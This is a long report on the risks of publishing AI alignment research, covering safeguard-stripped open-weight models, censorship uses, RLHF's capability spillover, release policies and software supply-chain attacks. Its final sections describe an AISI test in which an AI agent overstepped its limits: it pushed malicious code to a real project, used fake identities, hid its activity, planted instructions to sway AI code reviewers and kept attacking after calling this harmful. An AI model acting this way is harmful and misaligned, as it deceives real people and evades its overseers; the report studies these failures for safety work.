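| Model organisms | Someone can pass off a model with a hidden flaw as an ordinary one. | Concealment shown in the laboratory, misuse argued |

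The clearest case comes from interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. In 2024, researchers published findings on how language models represent refusal, and other people then used those findings to make models that no longer refuse.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 original models on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. Some were made by fine-tuning rather than with methods from refusal research, and for 21% the description doesn't indicate the technique. But in late 2025 a developer released a tool that automates the approach based on refusal research, and it produced 54% of the new models in the first quarter of 2026. Average output rose from about 89 models a month before the tool's release to about 338 afterwards.

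Removing one of these models from the site does little to stop its use, because other users have already made compressed copies and put them on separate accounts and sites. There are an average of 2.4 such copies for each original, and they run on ordinary computers.

10a Labs also found 1,643 public GitHub projects that use or recommend such models, and classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious. A language model classified the projects, and nobody checked its accuracy. The malicious category is broad: it includes content that exploits the lack of safeguards as well as tools for hacking and fraud. Only nine projects were dedicated malware generators. Finding a project on GitHub doesn't show that anyone has used it to commit a crime.

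In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found 52 web services and 229 GitHub projects that used models without safeguards, and 32 listings related to such models on three underground forums. The uses included writing malicious code, helping with hacking, and erotic role-play, some of it involving children. One service reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month.

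The same study identified 11,598 models without safeguards on Hugging Face, and a random check of 84 confirmed this for all of them. But the total includes models that never had any safeguards, such as the most popular one, a general-purpose base model with more than 19 million downloads. The total is therefore a poor measure of how often people have turned alignment research against its purpose.

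It is harder to say how much the refusal findings added to the harm. People could already remove safeguards by fine-tuning, but the findings made removal easier, and the tool made it much easier. Yet the number of new GitHub projects began to climb in mid-2025, months before the tool appeared, and went from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. 10a Labs links this growth to easier installation of the models, not to the number available. The misuse is well documented, but the risk added by the research itself could be much smaller than one would infer from the count of models.

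On preference data, 10a Labs found 178 malicious datasets and lists preference training among the techniques people use to remove safeguards. Alignment researchers developed this method, but the people misusing it apparently choose or make the data themselves. Neither 10a Labs nor Lin and colleagues describe anyone reversing a reward model that alignment researchers had released. An attacker would seldom need to when ordinary fine-tuning is enough.

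The worry about test sets shows mostly in what researchers withhold. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), which proposes a method for making reasoning models safer, restricts its attack datasets, prompts and automated testing programs to researchers who accept ethical conditions. This restriction is a precaution, not evidence of misuse. Lin and colleagues planned to be more open, publishing their list of unsafe models and a set of questions and answers written by such models. The list could help Hugging Face find models that break its rules, but it could also help criminals choose a model to use.

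There is even less record of model organisms being misused. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) describes a safety method that relies on components with unsafe knowledge, and withholds the weights of those components to avoid making harmful abilities easier to get. The open rebuild of Anthropic's auditing game shows that a model can hide a flaw, but that model's tendency to please reward models is of little use to a criminal. The two surveys of models without safeguards were not designed to find misused model organisms, so the absence of such cases is not evidence that misuse doesn't happen.

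### Changing the standard instead of the sign

In the position paper *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026), Ball and Hackemann argue that alignment methods are "purpose-agnostic tools". A censor can use them without reversing them. The training that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre, once somebody adds the massacre to the list of forbidden topics.

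Their main example is China, where the internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe". Companies must also have a set of 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model has to refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. This second set has nearly the same form as the harmful-request test sets that alignment researchers publish. The regulator has also revealed plans for a chatbot guided by Xi Jinping's political philosophy, in place of the charter or constitution used in other systems.

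Output filters are a more visible example. Journalists from the *Financial Times* saw the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping, then saw a refusal replace it. Ball and Hackemann infer that a filter had flagged the finished answer. This is likely but unconfirmed.

Private companies can do similar things. Elon Musk announced that he would "fix" answers he disliked from his company's model, Grok, and its tone soon changed. The cause was apparently an edit to the system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives before each conversation. Some of the edits also led Grok to praise Hitler, so rewriting a model's instructions does not always produce the intended behaviour.

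These documented uses of the methods aren't evidence that any particular release of code contributed, since a state that can dictate how companies train models doesn't need a published repository. Ball and Hackemann also discuss the objection that governments have other means of censorship, such as banning foreign models, as China has done. They ask for better tests of what models suppress, more disclosure to independent auditors, and competition between models, rather than an end to alignment research.

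Their argument also makes the figures on models without safeguards harder to interpret, because whether a given case is misuse depends partly on what the safeguard was protecting. Ball and Hackemann mention the view that jailbreaks are a kind of "freedom insurance" for people living under censorship, and one could defend removing a model's refusals in the same way. 10a Labs classed 75% of the projects as ambiguous rather than malicious because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

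### Helpful to whoever is in control

Successful alignment training can also make a model more dangerous. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines this problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. It starts from the philosopher Simon Friederich's argument that a fully aligned AGI would do whatever its operators wanted, including helping them dominate everyone else.

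They don't think this is true by definition. Alignment always means alignment with some group's goals, and if that group includes everyone whose interests matter morally, nobody is left outside it to be harmed. They also think partial alignment might be enough to prevent an AI from seizing power without making it an obedient weapon. But they expect a trade-off in practice because of how current methods work.

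Alignment methods usually aim to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make the model more useful to everyone, including criminals, and only harmlessness holds criminals back. Fine-tuning can cheaply remove the harmlessness and leave most of the model's general ability intact, so a malicious user can still benefit from the helpfulness training. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that Anthropic's researchers acknowledged a version of this problem when they introduced Constitutional AI, warning that the method makes it easier to train "pernicious systems".

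How much this matters depends on who has access. Anyone can type a prompt, but retraining a model requires its weights or a service that allows fine-tuning. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore regard open weights as the form of release most vulnerable to catastrophic misuse. They base this on reasoning about future systems, and it has not been tested directly. They do identify a risk that counting malicious projects would miss, since a criminal can benefit from alignment training without using any alignment code.

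### Does alignment research speed up AI development?

Alignment methods that make models more useful may also attract money and attention that speed up AI development as a whole, including the development of dangerous abilities. People have debated this mainly in the case of RLHF.

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI and co-wrote its 2019 paper, defended the research in an early 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers need to build basic solutions before they can make much progress on harder problems. Until someone made RLHF work, nobody could study how it fails, and most people would see little point in fixing failures they had never observed. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also need many of the same parts.

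He thought the harm was small, because companies could get nearly as far by training models to imitate good answers and would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He also thought that holding it back might have made matters worse, because people would have underestimated what models could do and then caught up more abruptly. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

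OpenAI had released ChatGPT about two months earlier, and critics saw it as a counterexample. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, a 2020 model that had attracted far less attention. He estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI and set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano answered that the underlying model had improved a good deal since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and showed the public what language models could already do. He thought a version trained only on examples of good conversations would have had much the same effect.

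Habryka's and Christiano's estimates were closer than their argument suggested. Habryka put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano was willing to accept. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT sped up progress towards AGI by one to four weeks, and Habryka guessed eight to 16 weeks. Habryka gave RLHF at least half the credit for ChatGPT's impact, so his figure for RLHF would be at least four to eight weeks.

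Another commenter argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers' work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, the work did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or in a different way, can matter a great deal, and that one has to weigh the harm against the benefit. This is a good answer, but it weakens his own defence. If getting RLHF a year or two early was valuable for safety, it also had some commercial value, even if RLHF was bound to arrive eventually.

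He also conceded that he had expected the more advanced methods to start working on fairly small models, and was wrong by a factor of about 100 in size. Most of the research that followed RLHF did not work well even on GPT-3, so safety researchers could have worked on something else while they waited for others to develop RLHF. He called this the most convincing argument that the early work had little impact.

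The dispute extends to model organisms. Christiano wanted researchers to build small examples of dangerous behaviour, such as an AI that cooperates until it can safely turn on its overseers. A commenter objected that an example realistic enough to teach anything would need some of the abilities that make future systems dangerous, so building it would advance those abilities. The objection is weaker against the model organisms described earlier, whose makers trained a particular flaw into an existing model, than it would be if researchers had to create a new ability to demonstrate the danger.

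### What later events show

ChatGPT's growth supported Habryka's view of its importance. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Its analysts could not recall a consumer internet application that had grown faster. But we can't tell from these figures how much of the growth came from RLHF and how much came from the chat page being free and simple.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, launched in February 2023, is weak evidence on whether a chatbot needs RLHF to be a viable product, because the comparison rests on a guess about how Microsoft trained it. The chatbot, also known as Sydney, behaved erratically and was sometimes hostile, and one forum member guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as evidence that RLHF is necessary. Another participant thought that Microsoft had done the supervised training badly, since earlier models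 trained without RLHF did not have some of the same faults.

GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, has the same general structure as RLHF, and researchers use the TRL library for both. In work on mathematics and code, developers have kept the reinforcement learning but often dropped the parts that made RLHF an alignment method. They reward correct answers instead of learned human preferences, and many switch off the KL penalty. Software used for alignment research therefore also helps make models more capable, much as critics feared.

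This doesn't prove that the early RLHF work caused the later progress. Reinforcement learning is much older than RLHF, and a company that wanted better mathematics scores had good reason to try it. The spread of DPO is also ambiguous evidence. It suggests that developers can do without the reward model and the reinforcement learning algorithm, which fits Christiano's remarks about substitutes, but DPO still learns from human preferences and grew out of RLHF research.

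Some of the benefits he hoped for have also appeared. Researchers now have real cases of models exploiting reward models, and the auditing game is based on one of these cases. Without working RLHF, its designers would have had to invent both the flaw and the training method in which it occurs.

Most of this argument is about whether to do the research at all, and it has limited bearing on whether to publish the code. OpenAI's public code from 2019 covered offline training of a small model, and the company built ChatGPT with its own private systems, so that release is very unlikely to have caused ChatGPT's success. Publication matters more for developers who would otherwise have to work out the method themselves. Well-documented training code probably saves them more effort than a classifier or a set of test questions, although there is less evidence that training code has been directly misused.

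## Deciding what to publish and on what terms

A developer with a finished alignment method can publish all of it, parts of it or only the paper. The usual starting point is the release's marginal risk, which is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it. This risk can be small even for something dangerous if people who want to do harm can already get something just as good.

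Kapoor and Bommasani (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a way to assess the marginal risk of publishing a model's weights. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps, which work for other parts of a release too:

1. Specify the threat.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without the release.
3. Identify the defences that already exist.
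4. Give evidence of how much risk the release adds.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

Kapoor and Bommasani found too little research to tell how much open models added to several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons. They also found that people who disagreed about the danger had often studied different steps under different assumptions. Open models have improved a great deal since then, so a low 2024 estimate of the danger needs redoing. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the most advanced open models tend to be only several months behind the leading closed ones.

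The developer has to weigh the misuse a release would add against the benefits it would add. Outsiders may find mistakes, as users of Open Instruct did with its KL penalty. People who protect systems can study a weakness before criminals exploit it. Other developers can use the method, which otherwise protects only one company's users. As with misuse, only the added benefit counts, and it is small if a nearly identical method is already public.

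### The moving baseline

If developers assess marginal risk by always comparing a new release with the previous one, each step can look harmless while the total risk keeps rising. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this well-known weakness to boiling a frog. For example, if every release raises the risk by 5% over the one before, 15 releases roughly double it (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08).

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to this comparison most strongly for open weights. If the estimate proves wrong, a company can withdraw a closed model within hours, but nobody can withdraw published weights, which then become part of the baseline for the next release. A fixed baseline, such as what people can do without AI, doesn't shift with each release, but it makes almost any capable model look risky. A developer therefore probably needs both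 comparisons, one to see what this release changes and one to see the cumulative change.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examine what determines whether published research helps attackers or defenders more. Attackers gain little if they would have found the knowledge anyway or cannot apply it, and defenders gain little if they already knew of the problem, if no good fix exists, or if the fix is too costly to deploy widely.

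Computer security researchers normally publish the flaws they find after warning the software's maker, because programmers can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems of large buildings, and the only complete remedy was to replace the systems by hand. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

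Shevlane and Dafoe think AI is often more like the locks, because AI misuse tends to exploit social habits. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no software patch can stop people trusting familiar voices. They tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of cases. But they consider only deliberate misuse and set aside the ordinary benefits of open science, so finding that publication would worsen misuse isn't enough to decide against it.

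The effect of publishing a way around a model's safeguards depends on whether the model is hosted or has open weights. A company that hosts a model can respond by changing the model or its filters. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but attackers will keep the old one. The same finding can therefore help defenders of hosted models and attackers of open ones, and delaying publication helps only if somebody can use the delay to fix something.

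Different parts of a release also help different people. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people skilled enough to use a piece of knowledge but not to discover it. A scientific insight is most useful to highly skilled groups that were close to finding it themselves. Code helps less skilled people, since experts could rebuild it from the paper. Weights help people who cannot afford to train the model.

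These zones matter less once attackers share their work. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary users need not remove a model's safeguards themselves, because one professional team can do it and publish the result. The thousands of models without safeguards on Hugging Face support this point. A developer should therefore ask what the most capable likely attacker could build and give away.

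Developers often justify publishing by arguing that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument, along with the claim that a paper adds only a little to what is already public. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. This conflicts with assessing marginal risk, which requires comparing a release with what is or soon will be available elsewhere. Their rule seems right for work that several teams are about to finish, since each team could otherwise use the others to justify publishing, but it seems too strict for material that has been public for years, because withholding another copy protects nobody.

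### One release, two decisions

The *Deep Ignorance* project on filtered training data shows why a developer should make this comparison for each part. O'Brien and colleagues published the models but withheld their "dataset of filtered pretraining data", which probably means the text about biological threats that the filter removed.

The models were weaker than other open-weight models of the time, so malicious users already had better options. Releasing the weights also helped outsiders, since Rosati and colleagues could hardly have tested the filtering without them.

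The risks and benefits are different for the withheld dataset. If it is the removed text, much of it is probably still available elsewhere, but a ready-made collection would save an attacker the work of finding it and make it easier to teach a filtered model what it had missed. Withholding it also makes it hard for outsiders to see how much harmless biology the filter discarded. O'Brien and colleagues describe the decision as an abundance of caution and give no estimate of the risk. Still, releasing the models without this dataset is sensible, because most of the checking depended on the models, while the data carried most of the avoidable risk.

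### Publishing alignment while keeping capabilities closed

Some people would decide what to publish by subject. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that governments should publish the code, training procedures and tests for their alignment methods, but not their methods for making models more capable. If the United States found a better way to detect deceptive answers and kept it secret, its rivals would go on building less safe systems, and everyone would suffer if one of them lost control. The essay argues that the United States would give up almost nothing by publishing the method, because alignment methods do not help anyone train a bigger model.

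The point about shared danger is good, since a safety advantage over a rival is worth little if the rival's accident harms both. The claim that publication has no downside is much weaker. RLHF made models more useful as well as better behaved, as the essay concedes. For methods that do both, it proposes removing the details that would improve capabilities, which would make the work harder to reproduce, possibly much harder. For example, where the code applies a KL penalty affects how capable the trained model is, and it is also what a reviewer most needs to see. The proposal works better for tests and monitoring tools, which add less to a model's abilities.

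Interpretability research is a useful test of whether alignment work can be separated from capabilities work, because its aim is to understand models, not to improve them. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan recommend deciding by how much a piece of work advances alignment compared with capabilities. Under their proposal, researchers would publish low-risk work widely and show high-risk work to a few trusted people first.

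They also identify the main difficulty with their proposal. Understanding a system better usually makes it easier to improve, so the work most useful for alignment is probably also the most useful for capabilities. One contributor, who signed as Lucius, doubted that anyone could tell in advance which insights would help alignment more than capabilities. If that doubt is justified, researchers cannot sort insights as the recommendation requires.

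The contributors disagreed widely. Nate Soares would have liked a large research community that shared its results only internally. Neel Nanda thought that worrying about indirect effects would paralyse the field, and that researchers should put more thought into choosing their projects. Stephen Casper, who later worked on *Deep Ignorance*, agreed that the choice of project comes first, and said that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it.

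Both sides of the debate over publishing interpretability research can cite H3, a type of language model meant to process long texts with less computation. Its designers drew on Anthropic's published interpretability research, and the later Hyena design built on H3. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* documents the connection but concludes that the two designs would probably not bring powerful AI much closer. A reply to the case study adds that such papers were unsurprising and should change few minds. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* claims more broadly that sustained study of attention, the mechanism by which models relate words to one another, has led to "numerous fundamental improvements". However, it counts informal analysis as interpretability, which makes the link easier to find.

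The spillover is real, but its size is unknown. Secrecy also makes tools harder to improve. A comment quoted in the discussion of *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* compares interpretability tools to cars and software libraries, which became good because many people used them, complained and made small repairs. This applies even more to reference implementations, because code that nobody outside the team has run usually contains undiscovered mistakes.

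### Publishing everything

The Open Secure AI Alliance, a Linux Foundation project whose partners include cloud computing and cybersecurity companies, makes no such distinction. Its *AI security has to be built in the open* argues that alignment mechanisms, like the rest of an AI system, should be "open, testable, and auditable". Defenders need to inspect their tools, adapt them and run them on machines they control. If many organisations test the same system, each can benefit from what the others find.

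Other teams' work on TAR supports this. They were able to expose its weaknesses because its developers had published the weights. Without those tests, other developers might have relied on TAR. Tse and colleagues add that testers with open weights can use the same tools as real attackers, which makes their tests more realistic.

But as the lock example shows, openness protects people only if, once a weakness is found, someone can repair it and distribute the repair. The Open Secure AI Alliance itself accepts some secrecy. Its proposed exchange for reports of AI incidents would collect them confidentially, warn those affected and then share the resulting safeguards. This is close to the practice in computer security and is more careful than publishing everything at once.

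### Holding back what cannot be withdrawn

The case for caution is that a developer can publish private weights later but cannot make published weights private again. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models as having "no undo button" and says that powerful ones should be open only once their safety has been demonstrated. It accepts that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of such models, but warns against treating this as evidence that they are safe.

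Tse and colleagues turn this into a procedure. Their framework, from Concordia AI (a Chinese safety organisation) and Z.AI (the company that makes the GLM open-weight models), divides releases into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even with the safeguards removed, and the developer publishes the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or releases in stages. In the red zone, it suspends the release. Because outsiders can modify open weights, an open-weight model should leave the green zone at a lower capability level than a closed model would.

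This argument is strong for the weights of a very capable model and much weaker for a few hundred lines of training code. Delay also has a drawback that the asymmetry hides, because the developer may already be using the private method in products, with any mistakes still in it. A trusted circle is also hard to organise. A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* who wanted less publication suggested nothing better than keeping work within a single research group, which leaves the group to check its own work.

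For most alignment methods, the default should be to publish the code and tests, and to decide separately how to handle highly capable weights and collected harmful data. The remaining problem is how to limit access to the riskier parts without making them impossible to check.

### Ways to limit a release

Developers have four common ways to publish less than everything.

| Method | Whom it hinders | Who cannot check the work | What the developer can reverse |
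|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Anyone who would misuse the release early | Everyone outside the current stage | The developer can stop between stages, but not after the weights are public |
| Access on application | People who cannot give an acceptable identity or purpose | Anyone the developer refuses or who has no recognised employer | The developer can refuse new applicants, but cannot recover copies |
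| Restricted licence | People and companies that obey licences | Researchers whose tests the terms forbid | The developer can relax the terms, but may be unable to tighten them for existing copies |
| Code without weights or data | People who cannot afford the training or collect the data | Researchers with the same problem | The developer can add the rest later, but cannot withdraw the code |

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019, when it held back the larger versions of GPT-2 for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that the delay was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe respond to this kind of argument by saying that one should consider all potential attackers, not just the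 most capable. That is fair as long as the capable ones keep their work private, but the students published theirs, so other people could use the model without being able to build it themselves.

The more basic problem was that the delay had no obvious end point. A software company uses the time to write a patch, but there was no equivalent fix for convincing text. A more recent delay had a clearer purpose. According to Tse and colleagues, selected security partners tested GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before wider access began, and Z.AI released the full weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. This is Z.AI's account of its own release, and only partners it had chosen could check the model early.

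Access on application can be informal. Grover is a model built at the University of Washington to write fake news so that others could learn to detect it. Its team published the code and data, but for some months sent the larger weights only to researchers who asked by email, before publishing those too. *DACE* (2026), which trains a model against a varied set of automated attacks, also restricts its attack material and removes some of the dangerous content. Such limits suit attack data, because most people who want to check a defence need only the defended model and a description of the attacks. They suit disputed claims less well, because the developer decides who may test them. If the developer instead hosts the model on its own servers and lets applicants use it there, it can cut off access later, but it also controls what they can examine.

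Licences are least effective against criminals, who are already breaking the law. They can influence companies and may give a developer grounds to have a harmful copy removed from a website. A permissive licence is hard to reverse. Apache 2.0, for example, grants its copyright permissions irrevocably, so if a developer changes the terms for a new version, people can still use the old version under the original terms.

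Withholding weights hinders attackers when training is expensive, but many alignment methods only briefly train a model that is already public. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) reports that all its experiments took about 153 hours of GPU time. At that scale, withholding weights would barely hinder an attacker. It would be a bigger problem for outsiders who want to check the result, because a model they train themselves may differ from the one in the paper. In the *RECLAIM* study, the best agent also did worse on papers that came without weights, though those papers may have differed in other ways.

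### What conferences ask before publication

Few alignment researchers have a board to review their releases, so a conference form is often the main outside prompt to consider misuse. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began requiring a statement of broader impact in 2020. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) notes that the official guidance was limited, though it did include instructions for authors who foresaw no impact on society.

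A checklist later replaced the statement. According to the instructions reproduced in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), the organisers reject papers without one, reviewers and ethics reviewers can see the answers, and the answers are published with the paper. One question is whether the paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of "data or models that have a high risk for misuse". Authors answer yes, no or not applicable, and explain in a sentence or two. Under the guidelines, they should make a good-faith effort to provide safeguards, such as usage rules, access restrictions or safety filters.

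Two recent alignment papers show how easily the question can overlook a release. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, propose a way to stop a policy from exploiting its reward model over repeated rounds of training. They gave reviewers the full source code but answered "not applicable" because they were offering a training method and no new high-risk data or models. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane gave the same answer for a change to preference training, but released no code, data or models. An earlier interpretability paper, *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), also answers "not applicable" for a release of analysis code.

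All three answers are reasonable under the wording, which covers data and models but not code. Another part of the guidelines exempts authors from warning of harms from a generic training algorithm. Most alignment code probably deserves that exemption, but it also means that researchers who release an RLHF program need not consider what happens if someone reverses the reward. The paper that released nothing passes as easily as one that released its code with care, although outsiders can check much less of it.

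Three papers are too few to show how often authors answer this way. The closest large study covers a different form, the Association for Computational Linguistics checklist. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) collected 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers at EMNLP 2025, a major conference on language processing. By their count, 53% of authors in the main track dismissed the question of whether they had discussed their work's potential risks. Across all questions, about 45% of the explanations for a "no" were missing or no longer than ten words.

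"Dismissed" is a strong word, since some of these papers may have had no risk worth discussing. The analysis of explanations included only 223 "no" answers to the risk question, out of 1,809 main-track papers, which suggests that most of the 53% chose "not applicable", an answer the form doesn't require authors to explain. Length is also a crude way to judge explanations. Both of the 2026 alignment papers gave reasons longer than ten words, so they would pass whether or not the reasons were good. Jinnath and Zhao also found authors who answered "yes", claiming to have discussed risks, but pointed to a section on technical limitations.

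NeurIPS has tried using a language model to catch weak checklist answers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) gives an example in which authors said they had discussed good and bad effects on society, then explained that there were no bad ones. The assistant's feedback was to identify some and consider how to reduce them. Such feedback can improve what authors write, but it comes when the work is finished and, in many cases, already online.

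Jinnath and Zhao want the form to reject empty explanations and reviewers to pay closer attention to the question about risk. For alignment research, it would also help to ask about each part of a release separately, including the training code. Authors could still answer that the code needs no safeguards, but they would have to say why.

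## Reviewing the code and proving which version is running

After a developer publishes the code for an alignment method, other people propose changes to it, install it and build on it. They need to know that nobody has since introduced a mistake or malicious code, and that the code a company runs is the same code they can read.

### How open-source review works

In most open-source projects, a contributor copies the code, edits the copy and submits the edit as a proposed change, which GitHub calls a pull request. Automated tests run on the new version. A maintainer, someone with authority over the project, reads the changed lines, perhaps asks for corrections, and merges the change into the main code. When enough changes have built up, a maintainer tags the code with a version number, builds an installable package and uploads it to a registry such as PyPI, where Python programmers get most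 of their software.

This routine is good at catching changes that visibly break something, but errors in training code often have no visible effect. Automated tests have to finish quickly, so they typically train a tiny model for a few steps and check that the program runs, which it does even with a misplaced KL penalty.

Even a test written for the penalty can miss the error if it checks only that the K1 estimate averages to the correct divergence. That test still passes when the program puts K1 in the loss, where the penalty does nothing useful.

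A better test would train a policy on the earlier two-answer example until it settles, then compare it with the known optimum. With β at 1, this would expose a reversed reward or K1 in the loss. K3 in the loss is hard to spot with β at 1 but clear at 0.1, so the test should use both values. The test needs no language model and could run on every proposed change.

### How many people read the code

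Publishing code doesn't guarantee that enough people will read it for Eric Raymond's maxim, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", to apply. The Heartbleed flaw was in the public code of OpenSSL, which encrypts a large part of the web's traffic, for about two years before anyone reported it in 2014. A 2022 census by Harvard and Linux Foundation researchers found that in 23% of about 50 of the most widely used packages, one developer had written more than 80% of the new code. The census didn't measure how many people reviewed the code, but a project with one active author may have nobody else who knows the code well enough to review it.

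A code repository's popularity is a poor measure of how many people have read the code. The GitHub page of SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lists 33,100 stars and 5,400 copies for the code behind the "For You" feed on the social network X, but a user can star or copy a repository with a click or two, without reading any of the code.

Research code is often worse off, because its authors move on once the paper is out. OpenAI has archived its 2019 RLHF repository, so a reader who finds a bug cannot get a fix merged. The users who diagnosed the problem with Open Instruct's KL penalty were training models with the code at the time. Active use by other people is probably a better sign than public availability that code has had some scrutiny.

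### Hostile maintainers and stolen credentials

Review also depends on the maintainer being honest. In 2024, a maintainer of xz, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux, hid a backdoor in two releases that would have let its owner run commands on affected machines. The maintainer, who used the name Jia Tan, had earlier contributed useful work for about two years, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the overworked original maintainer to share control. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor while investigating why remote logins were taking about half a second too long. By then the bad releases had reached mainly test editions of Linux.

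An attacker can also publish a malicious version without the maintainers' involvement. In March 2026, attackers used stolen publishing credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. LiteLLM is a library for sending requests to many companies' models through one interface, and several tools for evaluating models use it. The malicious versions searched the machines that installed them for passwords and access keys, which on an AI researcher's computer may include keys to model accounts and cloud servers. An engineer noticed the attack when a bug in the malware made a computer run out of memory, and PyPI blocked the versions within hours.

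A slow login exposed one attack and a crash exposed the other. Nobody caught either by reviewing a pull request, and a more careful attacker might have avoided both symptoms. The LiteLLM attack also shows that a team can read every line of its own alignment code and still run malicious code, because its program installs dozens of packages that other people maintain.

### The AI Security Institute incident

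In July 2026 an AI model attacked an open-source project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve cybersecurity challenges, such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

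In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public GitHub project unrelated to the test. It researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

Human review stopped it. A member of the public suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment, and the maintainer refused to merge it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but concedes that in several cases human vigilance only narrowly prevented it. AISI's own safeguards were slower. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI then shut down all the runs within an hour.

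The pressure on the maintainer resembled the xz campaign, but took days instead of years. Fake accounts work because maintainers often treat support from several users as evidence that a change is wanted. UK AISI also found that one agent had posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and that later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs. The company called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). In five of the eight other runs, which Anthropic also examined, the model expected an AI to review its code and tried to plant instructions that would sway the reviewer, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's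 Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A project that replaces its human reviewers with AI ones would therefore be exposed to a kind of attack that models already attempt.

The test was partly to blame. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable within the rules. UK AISI says this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also broke the rules in runs with correct instructions. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people because it assumed that models with alignment training would not need that instruction.

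### Did the model know the maintainer was real?

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident for AISI to find out how much this mattered, simulating every response from the outside world (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). On long tasks, a model works from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers added evidence to that summary that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test, then let the model continue. In separate runs, they asked it whether an attack would do harm.

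After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 edits. With an added section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

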